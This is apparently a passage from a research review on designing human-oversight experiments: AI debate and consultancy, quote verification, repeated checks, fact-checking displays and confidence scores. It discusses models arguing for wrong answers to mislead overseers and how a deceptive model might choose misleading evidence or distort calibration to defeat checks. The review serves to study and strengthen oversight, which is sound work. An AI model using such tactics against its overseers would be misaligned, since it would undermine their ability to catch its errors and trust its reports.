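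This evidence is a risky basis for removing the arguments from a human study, because model judges have weaknesses that people may not share. For example, they favored longer arguments and sometimes believed unverified quotations despite their instructions. People may also need an explanation to see why a passage matters. Among the human debates that ended in a wrong judgment, 26% concerned an answer that was hard to demonstrate with quotations, and 14% concerned an answer that required large inferences from the text. Still, quotations matter to human overseers, as 81% of the 16 who answered Khan and colleagues' questionnaire said they relied mostly on quotations.

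The single-turn study by Parrish and colleagues made a similar comparison with people. Fourteen professional writers read stories from a draft of the QuALITY dataset and defended either the right or the wrong answer to each question. For each answer, they wrote an argument of up to 500 characters and selected one to three snippets of up to 250 characters. They earned 10 cents when an overseer chose a right answer they had defended and 50 cents when an overseer chose a wrong one, so they had good reason to make the wrong answers convincing.

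The overseers were 194 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. They had 90 seconds with the story to choose between the two answers, and another 30 seconds to submit a choice after the material disappeared. Some questions came with the story alone, some also came with snippets for both answers, and some came with the story, snippets and arguments. Each overseer worked in all three conditions but never saw the same question twice.

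Parrish and colleagues divide the questions into three groups, according to whether the wrong answer had tempted hurried readers, unhurried readers or both when the QuALITY dataset was made. They report accuracy for each group as a percentage.

| Wrong answer had tempted | Story only | Story and snippets | Story, snippets and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried and unhurried readers | 68.0 | 73.3 | 71.7 |
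| Hurried readers only | 70.2 | 74.0 | 71.2 |
| Unhurried readers only | 62.5 | 72.3 | 67.7 |

Snippets raised accuracy by 4 to 10 percentage points and cut the median time from 69 seconds to 54. Adding the arguments brought accuracy back down by 2 to 5 points. Parrish and colleagues read this as no clear effect, which is sensible given how small the differences were.

Lack of reading time is an unlikely explanation, because limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds made little difference in pilots. Distrust may have contributed, since 21 of the 91 overseers who completed a survey said they ignored the arguments from the start or gave up on them after being misled. The two arguments for each question were also written independently, so neither included criticism of the other.

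In both comparisons, selected passages accounted for much of the benefit, although one used model judges and the other gave people access to the story. A new study with human overseers could easily add a condition that shows only the quotations. If overseers judged as well in that condition as they did with the full debate, the arguments would be adding nothing. Fact-checking studies can make a related comparison by showing the evidence an assistant found with or without its verdict.

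Designers should give both sides the same number of quoted snippets. In the single-turn study, each extra snippet made overseers about 3 percentage points more likely to choose the answer it supported, or 4 points when arguments were also shown. Some of that effect may reflect better evidence, but the overseers may also have been counting snippets.

### Search boxes and other open-ended tools

Quote verification needs a fixed text that contains the answer. In 2024, researchers at New York University piloted debates without such a text. They recruited five people with no programming experience as overseers and showed them a short computer function, an input, and two possible outputs. The overseers had to decide which output the function would produce, with help from either two debating models or a single consultant. The interface included a Bing search box so that they could check what the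 models told them about programming.

The two pilots each had ten debates and ten consultancies. The first used fairly easy functions and GPT-4-Turbo, and the second used harder ones and Claude 3 Opus. Overseers hardly used the search box, visiting an average of 0.95 websites in the first pilot and 0.7 in the second.

The researchers abandoned the project in this form because the models were poor at defending wrong answers. In one case, the function counted the sentences beginning with the word "I", and its input was "Hello world". A consultant assigned to defend the answer 1 could not point to any such sentence, so it appealed to the function's "abstract" and "metaphorical" logic, which did not convince the overseer. On the harder functions, models on both sides made too many mistakes. Overseers did so well in consultancy that the researchers considered the setting invalid, since they wanted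 to test oversight of models that can exploit a person's ignorance. They did not regard the pilots as evidence against debate.

The pilots provide equally little evidence about whether search helps. An overseer who has already spotted nonsense in a model's output has no reason to look anything up, and at least one overseer worked out the answer by following the function step by step. Search was also poorly suited to this task, because a search engine can explain what a programming symbol means but is unlikely to find a page on what a particular function does with a particular input.

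When overseers did not check the facts, they looked for other signs of honesty. One decided that a consultant was probably right because it gave the same evidence however the question was phrased. A model can repeat a false claim just as consistently, so a study that relies on search should teach overseers how to search. They could, for instance, ask each debater what to look up to test the other side's claims.

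A better tool would match the kind of evidence in the task. Michael and colleagues propose code interpreters for debates about programs and links to web pages for open-ended questions, while Khan and colleagues suggest experimental data for debates about physics. But the tool must not answer the whole question. If an interpreter could run the disputed function, the overseer would not need the models. Limiting it to single lines would let the overseer test individual claims while still depending on the models for the rest.

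### How errors build up over several checks

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* analyzes how two kinds of error in human checks accumulate over a review. A check may pass a false claim because it covers only part of the claim, or the person may carry out the check wrongly, for example by misreading a date. Michael and colleagues found that in human debates that ended in a wrong judgment, 38% of overseers had overlooked a clear argument from the honest side.

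Let *q* be the highest probability that a correctly executed check passes a false claim, and *c* the lowest probability that the person executes it correctly. A false claim is caught if the person executes the check correctly and the check exposes the error, which happens with a probability of at least *c*(1 − *q*). So for a single check:

Probability that a false claim passes ≤ 1 − *c*(1 − *q*)

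Suppose the overseer accepts a claim only if it passes all *n* checks, and *q* and *c* are the same in every round. A false claim then gets through with a probability of at most [1 − *c*(1 − *q*)]ⁿ. A true claim gets through with a probability of at least *c*ⁿ, provided the model always supplies the information requested. Both bounds are for the worst case, in which every human mistake passes a false claim or fails a true one.

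For example, a check might miss half of all false claims (*q* = 0.5), and a person might carry it out correctly 95% of the time (*c* = 0.95).

| Checks passed in a row | False claim accepted, at most | True claim accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 95.0% |
| 2 | 27.6% | 90.3% |
| 3 | 14.5% | 85.7% |
| 4 | 7.6% | 81.5% |
| 5 | 4.0% | 77.4% |

If the study must accept no more than 10% of false claims and at least 80% of true ones, it needs exactly four checks. With three, the bound on false claims is too high, and with five, too many true claims may fail. Small changes in human reliability greatly affect this result. At 99% reliability, any number of checks from 4 to 22 meets both targets, while at 90% no number does. Making each check easier, perhaps by placing the two records side by side, may therefore be more useful than adding checks.

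These calculations do not require the rounds to be independent, but *q* and *c* must hold in every round, whatever happened before. They must hold even when a model deliberately presents accurate information in a confusing way. The paper assumes values for human reliability rather than measuring them, because its simulations used only models. An average from a pilot would show whether the plan is realistic, but it would not prove that *c* holds in the worst case.

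Planted errors are one way to get such an average. Parrish and colleagues designed about 10% of the items in the single-turn study as easy traps. In the conditions with snippets, for example, the wrong answer came with material from an unrelated question. Across all conditions, the median overseer got 88.9% of the traps right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The overseers were working quickly for small payments, and a better-paid group with more time might do better. But if people make mistakes on checks this easy, a designer should not assume 99% reliability on harder ones.

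The value of *q* depends on how the overseer chooses what to check. In the paper's main example, a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organizer lists every requirement, such as that no speaker is in two sessions at once, and picks one at random to check against the records. If there are 100 requirements and the schedule breaks one, each check has a 1% chance of finding it. With a person who is right 90% of the time, it takes more than 300 passed checks to bring the chance of accepting a bad schedule below 5%. A good schedule would almost never pass that many checks, because a single human mistake can end the review.

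Random selection at least gives a known value for *q*, which isn't available when the model picks the evidence, as it does with quotations in a debate or consultancy. The verifier almost never passes an invented quotation, but no one knows how often a set of genuine quotations will support a wrong answer. An overseer can follow up on suspicious points in some rounds and check something at random in others. The guarantee still holds if the probability of a random check is fixed before each round, but it weakens as random checks become rarer.

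Breaking a large check into smaller ones can help, but only if the smaller ones are much easier. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* illustrates this with a person checking the product of two matrices (grids of numbers). Under the paper's assumptions about difficulty, recalculating the whole product leaves up to a 6.2% chance of accepting a wrong result. Five quick randomized tests, with the same total effort, reduce this to 3.3%. If the full calculation is assumed to be only half as demanding, the 6.2% falls to 3.4% and the tests have almost no advantage.

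### When a few checks do harm

An experiment from 2026 suggests that a few checks can be worse than none. Its judges were language models, not people. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, debated 106 questions about invented countries, three times each. The debaters could read a page-long description of the country, but the judge could not. After reading the debate, the judge could ask another model, the oracle, whether the description supported particular statements. The oracle was supposed to answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

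The table shows how often each judge chose the wrong answer. One judge was the same model as the debaters, and the other was a much smaller model.

| Questions allowed to the oracle | Large judge | Small judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not run |

Each figure comes from 318 debates, except the one for 20 questions, which comes from 39. For the large judge, the increase from 1.9% to 8.8% is too big to be plausibly due to chance, even if the three debates on each question are counted as one. The evidence for the small judge is weaker, because only the increase with two questions stands out, and it could be partly due to chance. The score with 20 questions was perfect, but with so few debates the true error rate could still be as high as 7%.

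The transcripts show two main causes of the new errors. About 60% of the large judge's new errors began when the oracle rejected a true or roughly true statement from the honest debater. In one case, the judge asked whether a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The oracle answered "no", but it should have answered "not addressed" because the description recorded the payment and did not mention any dispute. About 80% of the small judge's new errors came from checking a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater. The oracle confirmed the statement, and the judge wrongly took this as support for the whole argument.

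People could easily make the second mistake. A verified mark next to a genuine but irrelevant quotation invites the same inference, and the Si Pond argument shows that writers do produce such quotations. But the experiment cannot show how often people would make it. The large judge was also right 98% of the time without checks, so checking could raise its accuracy by only about two percentage points but could lower it much more. Stronger dishonest debaters might have made the oracle more useful.

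The result is compatible with the benefit that Khan and colleagues found from verified quotations, even though both tests used model judges. Their software applied an exact rule to every tagged quotation on both sides. The oracle, by contrast, made mistakes and checked only the few statements the judge picked, which could leave one side with a confirmed claim and the other with none.

A tool that answers overseers' questions should show the passage each answer is based on, so that overseers can see when "no" means that the source doesn't address the question. If the number of checks is limited, the interface could require the overseer to check each side's main claim first. A pilot should include a group with no checks, because otherwise the designer can't tell whether the tool is helping or misleading people.

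## Deciding whether to show the model's verdict, reasoning and confidence

An assistant that finds evidence for an overseer usually also reaches its own conclusion. The interface can show that verdict, the model's reasoning and its confidence, or leave any of them out. In experiments, people often follow a displayed verdict when they shouldn't, even though they are free to ignore it.

Jain and colleagues cite two earlier studies of the problem. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explaining a model's advice could make people rely on it too much. Giving explanations both for and against an answer reduced this over-reliance but led people to reject good advice more often. Si and colleagues (2023) found a similar trade-off with language models that check facts, although passages retrieved from the web did not cause over-reliance. Jain and colleagues built a single fact-checking assistant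 and showed different parts of its output to different people to find out which parts cause the problem.

### Ten versions of one fact-check

The raters in this experiment judged whether single sentences were accurate. The sentences came from answers that Google's Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers had labeled each sentence, and the majority label counted as correct.

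The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained on human-written fact-checks. In one example, it checks whether strawberries are a good source of vitamin C. It splits this into two claims, that strawberries contain the vitamin and that they supply a significant part of the daily requirement. It searches the web and copies relevant passages, including one that gives an adult's daily requirement as 40 mg and another that gives the content of 100 g of strawberries as 58.8 mg. It then explains why each claim holds and gives the verdict "Accurate" with 95% confidence. To get the confidence score, Jain and colleagues ran the assistant 50 times on each sentence and took the share of correctly formatted runs that reached the most common verdict.

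Across all 1,918 sentences, the assistant was right 87.7% of the time and unaided raters 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the assistant was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of unaided raters was right 71.3% of the time. The best division of labor was therefore to send these 280 sentences to people and let the assistant rate the rest alone. It was still unclear whether an assistant could help people on sentences it rated less accurately than they did.

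Ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each, rated sentences with different displays. Participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies, and all could search the web. The table shows the percentage of correct ratings on the 280 sentences. Where the paper gives no percentage, "better" and "worse" mean a statistically significant difference from unaided raters.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
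|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the assistant | 67.3 | 71.3 | 61.5 |
| Search results | 68.7 | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3 | 79.3 | 64.0 |
| The same, with reasoning | no clear change | better | no clear change |
| The same, with reasoning and confidence | no clear change | better | no clear change |
| The same, with reasoning and verdict | 69.8 | 86 | about 45 |
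| The same, with reasoning, verdict and confidence | no clear change | 84 | worse |
| Verdict only | no clear change | better | no clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | no clear change | better | worse |
| Two full fact-checks with opposite verdicts | 64.9 | no clear change | no clear change |

The paper gives unaided accuracy as 69.3% in a figure caption and 67.3% in its statistical appendix, but only 67.3% agrees with the accuracies in the last two columns. The "about 45" is calculated from the other numbers in its row, given that the assistant was right on 60.5% of the sentences.

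### What a verdict does when it is right and when it is wrong

Adding reasoning and a verdict to the quotations raised accuracy from 79% to 86% when the assistant was right and lowered it from 64% to about 45% when the assistant was wrong. Compared with having no assistant, accuracy with this display was about 15 points higher on sentences the assistant got right and about 16 points lower on those it got wrong. These effects nearly canceled out, so overall accuracy looked unremarkable.

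The likely reason is that a verdict with reasoning gives raters both a conclusion and an argument for it, and checking the argument takes more effort than accepting it. Raters who see only quotations have to reach a conclusion themselves. They may also benefit from quotations the assistant misinterpreted. Suppose the assistant had copied both vitamin C figures correctly but compared them wrongly. Its verdict would be wrong, but a rater who read the two quotations could still get the answer right. Jain and colleagues point out that they sorted sentences only by whether the final verdict was right, so some of the "wrong" fact-checks may have contained sound evidence.

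Hiding the verdict while keeping the reasoning hides very little. In the strawberry example, the reasoning includes the statement that multiple sources confirm the first claim, which makes the verdict easy to infer. Neither reasoning without a verdict nor a verdict alone caused a statistically significant loss when the assistant was wrong. But the largest loss among these displays was almost the same size as the significant loss from a verdict with confidence (regression coefficients of −0.343 and −0.356), so this evidence doesn't show that any of them is safe.

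A more recent experiment, reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), separated the effect of the explanation from that of the answer. People's accuracy was 37.0% when they first answered alone, 49.8% after they saw the model's answer, and 48.8% after they then saw its explanation. The explanation did not improve accuracy, although people's confidence rose over the three stages.

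The display with two opposing fact-checks resembled a one-round debate, and it neither helped nor hurt raters much. Raters may have ignored it. It contained twice as much text as the next-longest display, and the assistant had not been trained to argue for a verdict it would not have chosen. The display prevented the over-reliance that a single full fact-check caused, but it also lacked the benefit of the single fact-check.

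The assistant still misled raters despite warnings and an offer of extra pay. Every display from the assistant carried warnings that it could be misleading. In three further groups, Jain and colleagues offered raters double pay for getting at least 80% of their ratings right. Among raters without the assistant, the offer raised accuracy on the sentences the assistant had got wrong from 61.4% to 67.1%. But with the same offer, raters who saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict did much worse on those sentences than unaided raters.

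All the displays slowed raters down, and raters who saw only search results took longest. A designer who pays by the hour will get fewer judgments for the same money with an evidence display, and should include that cost when comparing it with hiring more unaided raters.

### How far to trust the result for evidence

Of the nine displays tested, only the quotation display significantly improved accuracy across the 280 sentences (p = .023). But if none of the nine had any effect, the probability that at least one would reach p = .023 by chance could be as high as 9 × .023, or 21%. The usual correction for nine comparisons requires a p-value below .0056, and .023 is well above that.

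When the assistant was wrong, both displays that combined quotations, reasoning and a verdict lowered accuracy (p < .001), and both effects remained significant after the correction. Showing a verdict with only a confidence score also lowered accuracy, but that effect (p = .042) was not significant after the correction. The experiment therefore gives better grounds for leaving out a reasoned verdict than for expecting quotations to help.

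A later wave of the study further weakens the case for quotations. Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of raters, many of whom had by then practiced fact-checking, and tested four groups averaging 471 people. Unaided accuracy on the 280 sentences had risen from 67.3% to 74.1%. Quotations no longer improved accuracy significantly, and the full display with confidence reduced it to 70.0% (p = .004). The full display without confidence did not reduce accuracy significantly.

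The paper's explanation is that practiced raters no longer needed the help. This is plausible, but the sentences had also changed. In the earlier wave, raters saw only sentences on which the assistant's confidence was 75% or lower. In the later wave, they saw the whole collection, on which the assistant was right 87.7% of the time. Raters who had watched it get many easy sentences right may have trusted it more on the hard ones. It's also possible that quotations never helped much and the first result was partly luck.

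Practice also affects the study's main comparison. When people rated the 280 sentences and the assistant rated the rest, accuracy over the whole collection was 89.3% with unaided raters and 91.3% with raters who saw quotations. But the unaided ratings came from the first wave, and the assisted ones from a later round open to everyone who had taken part before. With quotations, individual raters in that round scored 75.1% on the 280 sentences, hardly more than the 74.1% that practiced raters later reached without them. When both groups worked in the same wave, the combined accuracy was 90.5% with quotations and 90.3% without, a difference of about four sentences in 1,918.

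Dividing the work between people and the assistant was still worthwhile, since in that wave it beat the assistant alone by almost three points. But it is unclear whether showing people the assistant's quotations added anything.

### The model accuracy at which a verdict display wins

The assistant was right on only 60.5% of the 280 sentences. A more accurate assistant's verdicts would help more often and harm less often, so above some level of accuracy a verdict display should work better than an evidence display. That level can be estimated from the split accuracies.

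Let *p* be the share of sentences on which the model is right. If raters would respond to right and wrong verdicts as they did in the experiment, then:

Accuracy with quotations, reasoning and verdict = 0.86*p* + 0.45(1 − *p*)

Accuracy with quotations only = 0.793*p* + 0.64(1 − *p*)

Compared with quotations only, the verdict display gains 0.067 when the model is right and loses 0.19 when it is wrong. The two are equal when 0.067*p* = 0.19(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 0.19 ÷ (0.19 + 0.067), or about 74%. For any pair of displays of which one is better when the model is right and the other when it is wrong, the same rule applies:

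Break-even accuracy = loss when wrong ÷ (loss when wrong + gain when right)

The next table applies these formulas, and the matching one for unaided raters, to models of different accuracy.

| Model accuracy | Unaided raters | Quotations only | Quotations, reasoning and verdict | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 65.4 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 40.0 |
| 60.5% | 67.4 | 73.3 | 69.8 | 60.5 |
| 74% | 68.8 | 75.3 | 75.3 | 74.0 |
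| 90% | 70.3 | 77.8 | 81.9 | 90.0 |

Once the model is right more than about 76% of the time, accepting its answer without involving anyone is more accurate than using any of the displays (last column), because people overrule some correct verdicts. The verdict display is therefore the most accurate option only between about 74% and 76%, since people do better with quotations below that range. The later wave followed a similar pattern. On sentences where the assistant was more confident, people did better with some of the fuller displays than with quotations alone, but the assistant by itself did better still.

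The 74% break-even accuracy is a rough estimate. It would be 86% if the true gain from a right verdict were 3 points instead of 6.7, and 66% if the gain were 10 points. Differences of that size could easily arise by chance with groups of about 72 people.

The calculation also assumes that the rates at which people follow right and wrong verdicts don't change with the model's overall accuracy. People who learn that a model is usually right will probably follow it more, which makes them more accurate when it is right and less accurate when it is wrong. A different set of sentences could also be easier or harder to judge. The 64% for quotations also depends on the assistant having made honest mistakes. A deceptive model could choose quotations that mislead people, and no version of this experiment tested that.

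### Researching a verdict after reading it

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested whether giving people time to investigate a model's verdict is enough to keep it from misleading them. They recorded what people believed before and after seeing the model's answer. The questions had two options each and covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. The model had answered exactly 75% of them correctly.

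In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each. They stated a probability for each answer, chatted with GPT-3.5, and then revised the probabilities. Before chatting, half of them read two arguments by the model, one in favor of each answer.

The chats raised accuracy from 55% to 71%, but people could have scored 75% by always accepting the model's initial answer. Those who read the two arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, but the two groups' improvements did not differ significantly. People ended up right about 82% of the time when the model's initial answer was right, but on only 72 of 192 questions (37.5%) when it was wrong.

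On those 192 questions, people who had read both arguments did significantly better than those who had not. This is encouraging for debate, although Recchia and colleagues had not planned the analysis in advance and each person contributed only one such question. The result differs from the fact-checking experiment, where two opposing fact-checks had no clear effect. In Recchia and colleagues' study, the arguments started a conversation in which people could follow up on points of disagreement, while the fact-checking raters could not ask questions and had much more to read.

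In the successful chats, people also often depended on the model's inconsistency. In 20 of the 72, GPT-3.5 supported the right answer during the chat even though it had chosen the wrong one beforehand. In another 40, people caught the model contradicting itself, worked out the answer by approaching the question in several ways, or did both. A model that was good at deceiving its overseers would give them fewer contradictions to find.

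The published version of the work, *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), raises a related doubt about Bowman and colleagues' free-chat study. On the exam questions, people who ended up with the right answer had written an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who ended up wrong, and accuracy was highest when people wrote nothing. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants often answered for themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. A person and a model could outperform either one alone this way even if the person couldn't recognize the model's mistakes, but the advantage would disappear once the model knew everything the person did. The message counts don't prove that participants did this, because people probably also write more when a question is hard.

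The second experiment gave people far more opportunity to check. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who answered 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, a participant went through these steps:

1. They gave a probability for each answer.
2. They read GPT-4's answer and the argument for it, knowing that such answers were right most of the time but not always. Half the participants also received six questions, written by GPT-4, that they might research to test its answer.
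3. They gave new probabilities.
4. They researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using any generative AI.
5. They gave final probabilities.

One question was which Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" was better. The two options differed by one word, which meant "cry" in one and "scream" in the other, according to GPT-4. The first step in its suggested research was to look up those two words.

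Final accuracy was 73% with the research questions and 74% without them, close to the 75% that GPT-4 scored alone. Individual scores varied little around those averages, as you would expect if most people usually ended up agreeing with the model. Ten other people researched the same questions without the model's help and also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. A sample of ten is too small to show that the model's answers held back the best researchers, but a larger study should test whether they do.

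The most worrying result is that people in both groups were, on average, more confident in GPT-4's answers after doing online research, even when those answers were wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research was of some use.

In individual cases, some increase in confidence is reasonable. Suppose an overseer gives the model's answer a 75% chance of being right. Suppose also that research would expose one in five wrong answers and never cast doubt on a right one. If the research turns up no problem, the overseer's confidence should rise to 0.75 ÷ (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.8), or about 79%. If it exposes an error, confidence should drop to zero. Averaged over all the wrong answers, confidence should therefore fall from 75% to about 63%. Since average confidence rose instead, people must have missed contradictions or given agreement more weight than it deserved.

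Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor information that supports existing beliefs. Participants' explanations fit that account. Several took the absence of contrary information as confirmation, and one who had struggled with a legal question wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". But that sounds more like a lack of knowledge than bias. To separate the two causes, a study would need a sizable group of participants who did the same research and stated their probabilities before learning the model's answer.

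One likely reason the research questions did not help is that many were poor. For the 12 questions GPT-4 had answered wrongly, experts judged that only 39% of its suggested research questions were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer. In the first wave of participants, the group with suggestions was slightly less accurate than the group without (72% against 74%, p = .027). The difference disappeared in a second wave, for which Recchia and colleagues changed the instructions and paid a bonus of $15 for most correct answers, but confidence in wrong answers still rose after research.

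### Displaying the model's confidence

The fact-checking experiment offers little support for the idea that a confidence score could correct for all this by warning the overseer which verdicts to distrust. Among raters who saw quotations, reasoning and a verdict, adding the score hardly changed accuracy when the assistant was right (84% against 86%). People still over-relied on the assistant when it was wrong, even though the display showed its confidence both as a level (low, medium or high) and as a rounded percentage, which was not far above 50% on those sentences.

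However, this was a hard test for confidence scores. On the 280 sentences, the score could only vary between 50% and 62%, so it barely distinguished the assistant's right verdicts from its wrong ones. Raters could take it as a reason to be careful in general, but couldn't use it to decide which verdicts to doubt. Over the whole collection the scores were fairly well calibrated, and Jain and colleagues used them more effectively to decide which sentences to send to people.

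Uncertainty can also be expressed in words. Kim and colleagues (2024) found that people relied less on a model's wrong answers when these began with "I'm not sure, but...". The impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, borrowed measures from that study to test how detailed a display of uncertainty should be. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers by GPT-4o-mini, half of them wrong. One group saw only the answers. A second saw a bar with one uncertainty score for the whole answer, a third a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, and a fourth the answer with its uncertain words shaded red.

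| Display of uncertainty | Accuracy when the model was right (%) | Accuracy when the model was wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0 | 52.8 |
| Whole answer | 76.8 | 43.7 |
| Each step of the reasoning | 81.6 | 49.4 |
| Each word | 88.1 | 41.7 |

None of the displays improved accuracy overall. Shaded words made people agree with the model more often, whether or not it was right. The diagram of reasoning steps made people check less, with web searches on 25% of questions, compared with 34% without a display, and fewer clicks on the links in the answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people may have judged reliability from the diagram and felt no need to look elsewhere. This is a serious drawback for an oversight study, because the scores come from the same model that the overseer is supposed to check.

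These results don't rule out that a better score would help. The uncertainty estimates were often too low on wrong answers, and Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately kept them that way to reflect how current methods behave. The three displays also used scores computed by different methods, so the differences between them may not come from the level of detail alone.

People do notice confidence scores. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 participants were more confident in their own decisions when the model's certainty was high. Their confidence was the same whether they saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty, an explanation of its verdict or no explanation. If overseers adopt the model's certainty as their own, an overconfident model will make them overconfident too.

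With feedback, people can learn to correct for a misleading confidence score. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) asked 200 people to make 50 judgments each about whether an AI had correctly named the most common color in a cloud of moving dots. The colors were equally common, so the AI's stated confidence was the only useful clue. After each judgment, participants learned whether they had been right. With an overconfident AI, their accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten, about the same as the 86% reached with a well-calibrated AI. When high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong, accuracy rose from 42% to only 69%, and 44% of participants never learned to use the score properly.

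Overseers outside a study rarely get such feedback, because nobody knows the right answers. The task was also much simpler than judging an argument, and the scores were unusually informative, since a perfect observer could have been right 97% of the time. Still, a few dozen practice questions with answers take little effort to provide, and they might let overseers learn how often a model is right when it reports 80% confidence before the main study begins. This only works if a given confidence level corresponds to the same accuracy on the practice questions and in the main study, which a deceptive model could prevent.

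### Choosing what to display

When a single assistant helps overseers check facts, the most cautious choice is to show quotations and search results without the reasoning or verdict. This caused no detectable over-reliance in the ten-group fact-checking experiment, though its benefit is uncertain. The quotations still need to be good. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research in which citations increased people's trust even when the citations only weakly supported the answer. The model's verdict can also influence which passages it selects, even if the interface hides that verdict.

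Hiding the verdict makes a study less realistic if overseers will normally know it. Recchia and colleagues point out that someone who evaluates a powerful model often already knows its answer or can guess it. A person checking whether a model is telling the truth about its own goals already knows what the model claims. A study of this kind of situation should show the verdict to at least one group and test whether the oversight method still works for people who start out believing the model.

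Every study that displays verdicts should report how accurate participants would have been if they had accepted all of them. In both of Recchia and colleagues' experiments, participants' final answers were much more accurate than their first guesses, but no more accurate than accepting every verdict would have been. Without that comparison, the improvement would have looked like successful oversight.

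The designer also has to decide how many of the verdicts should be wrong. If the model is right 90% of the time, only about 50 of 500 judgments will be on wrong verdicts, and the margin of error for accuracy on those will be about 14 percentage points. Making half the verdicts wrong reduces it to about 6 points, and the break-even formulas can then convert accuracy on right and wrong verdicts into an estimate for a model that errs less often. But people may notice that the model is often wrong and trust it less than they would in practice. The designer can test for this by giving a smaller group the realistic mix and checking whether they follow wrong verdicts at the same rate.

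## Laying out the screen and removing accidental clues

Overseers can miss a good argument if the screen is badly arranged. The interface can also contain clues that have nothing to do with the arguments, such as a long pause before every false statement. Overseers who notice these clues will seem better at judging arguments than they are.

### The screen in the story debates

Michael and colleagues divided the overseer's screen into two panels. The right panel held the transcript, and the left panel collected all the quotations so far, in the order they appear in the story. The overseer wrote replies and entered probabilities on the same screen, beside a graph of the score they would get depending on which answer was correct.

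The transcript shows who answered whom, and the yellow highlighting distinguishes verified text from the debaters' own words. The quote panel helps an overseer who has not read the story keep track of which event came first, since debaters quote passages in whatever order suits their case.

In the Pashkov debate, the order of events helped settle the question. Side B quoted a friendly arms deal with the Cubans, and side A quoted the planted invoice and the arrests. All of the quotations were genuine, but each came with its position in the story, which was about 2,100 for the deal, 3,700 for the invoice and 5,900 for the arrests. In the final comment, the overseer pointed out that "all of A's ev [evidence] postdates B's" and that B had not contested this.

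The numbers also let the overseer ask for the text in a specific gap. The overseer twice told the side defending the wrong answer to quote everything between numbers 2021 and 2123. Only part of this fit within the quote limit, but that part showed the invoice ending up in Pashkov's pocket, which supported the other side.

Nobody has tested how much the quote panel helps. Khan and colleagues describe a simpler screen with only the question, the transcript and the two answers, and their overseers were right slightly more often than those who had the panel. But the two studies used different debaters and questions, so comparing them doesn't show which screen is better. Story order can mislead overseers if the story contains flashbacks.

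Simple layout choices might prevent some errors. Michael and colleagues found that the overseer had misread or misinterpreted the question in 17% of the human debates that ended in a wrong judgment, so the question and both answers should stay in view while the transcript scrolls. In 3% to 4% of the wrong judgments in Khan and colleagues' test, the overseer selected one answer but wrote an explanation supporting the other. The full text of each answer should therefore appear next to the control that selects it, instead of just "A" or "B".

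### Length limits, expandable sections and warnings

Before their main test, Khan and colleagues tried two argument lengths on people, 80 to 110 words and 300 to 350 words, and collected 578 judgments on 32 questions. Accuracy in static debates stayed between 86% and 92% across all their batches with GPT-4 models, which suggests that length made little difference. In an earlier questionnaire, 9 of 16 overseers said that longer arguments were easier to judge, and 6 saw no difference.

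Length limits are still useful as a control, and both research groups gave a consultant the same allowance as two debaters combined. But equal limits don't guarantee equal amounts of text. In Michael and colleagues' study, human debaters together wrote 1,319 characters per round and human consultants wrote 1,004, of the 1,500 allowed. The consultancies lasted longer, so the totals were closer, at roughly 3,600 characters per debate and 4,000 per consultancy. The write-up should report both the limit and the amount of text people read.

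Models often miss a word target, so Khan and colleagues asked each debater for 100 words, generated spare arguments and threw out any outside 70 to 150 words. They doubled these numbers for consultants. If too few arguments qualified, the software cut the long ones and added a visible note that it had done so. A designer who copies this should check that the note doesn't appear more often on one side.

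There is much less evidence on expandable sections. Parrish and colleagues used a similar feature, snippets that scrolled the story to the quoted passage when clicked, but did not test it separately. Expandable sections might have made the long display with two opposing fact-checks easier to use. But some overseers will never open them, so people in the same group will judge different evidence. If a debate screen hides any text behind a button, it should do so equally for both sides, and the software should record who opened it.

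Warnings are common but largely untested. Raters in the fact-checking experiment still followed wrong verdicts despite the warnings. The warnings may have helped somewhat, but every assisted group received one, so there was no unwarned group to compare them with. An instruction to trust only the yellow text is probably more useful than a general warning because it tells the overseer what to do.

### Response time and answer position

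Michael and colleagues released both speeches of a debate together, so judges couldn't see which side was slower. The slower side is often the one defending the wrong answer. Consultancy has no second speech to wait for, but the designer can deliver every reply after the same delay, long enough to cover nearly all of them. Response times may need to be hidden as much when models write the arguments as when people do. Khan and colleagues' debaters reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before each argument, and defending a false answer could plausibly take more reasoning. Showing a finished transcript avoids the problem completely.

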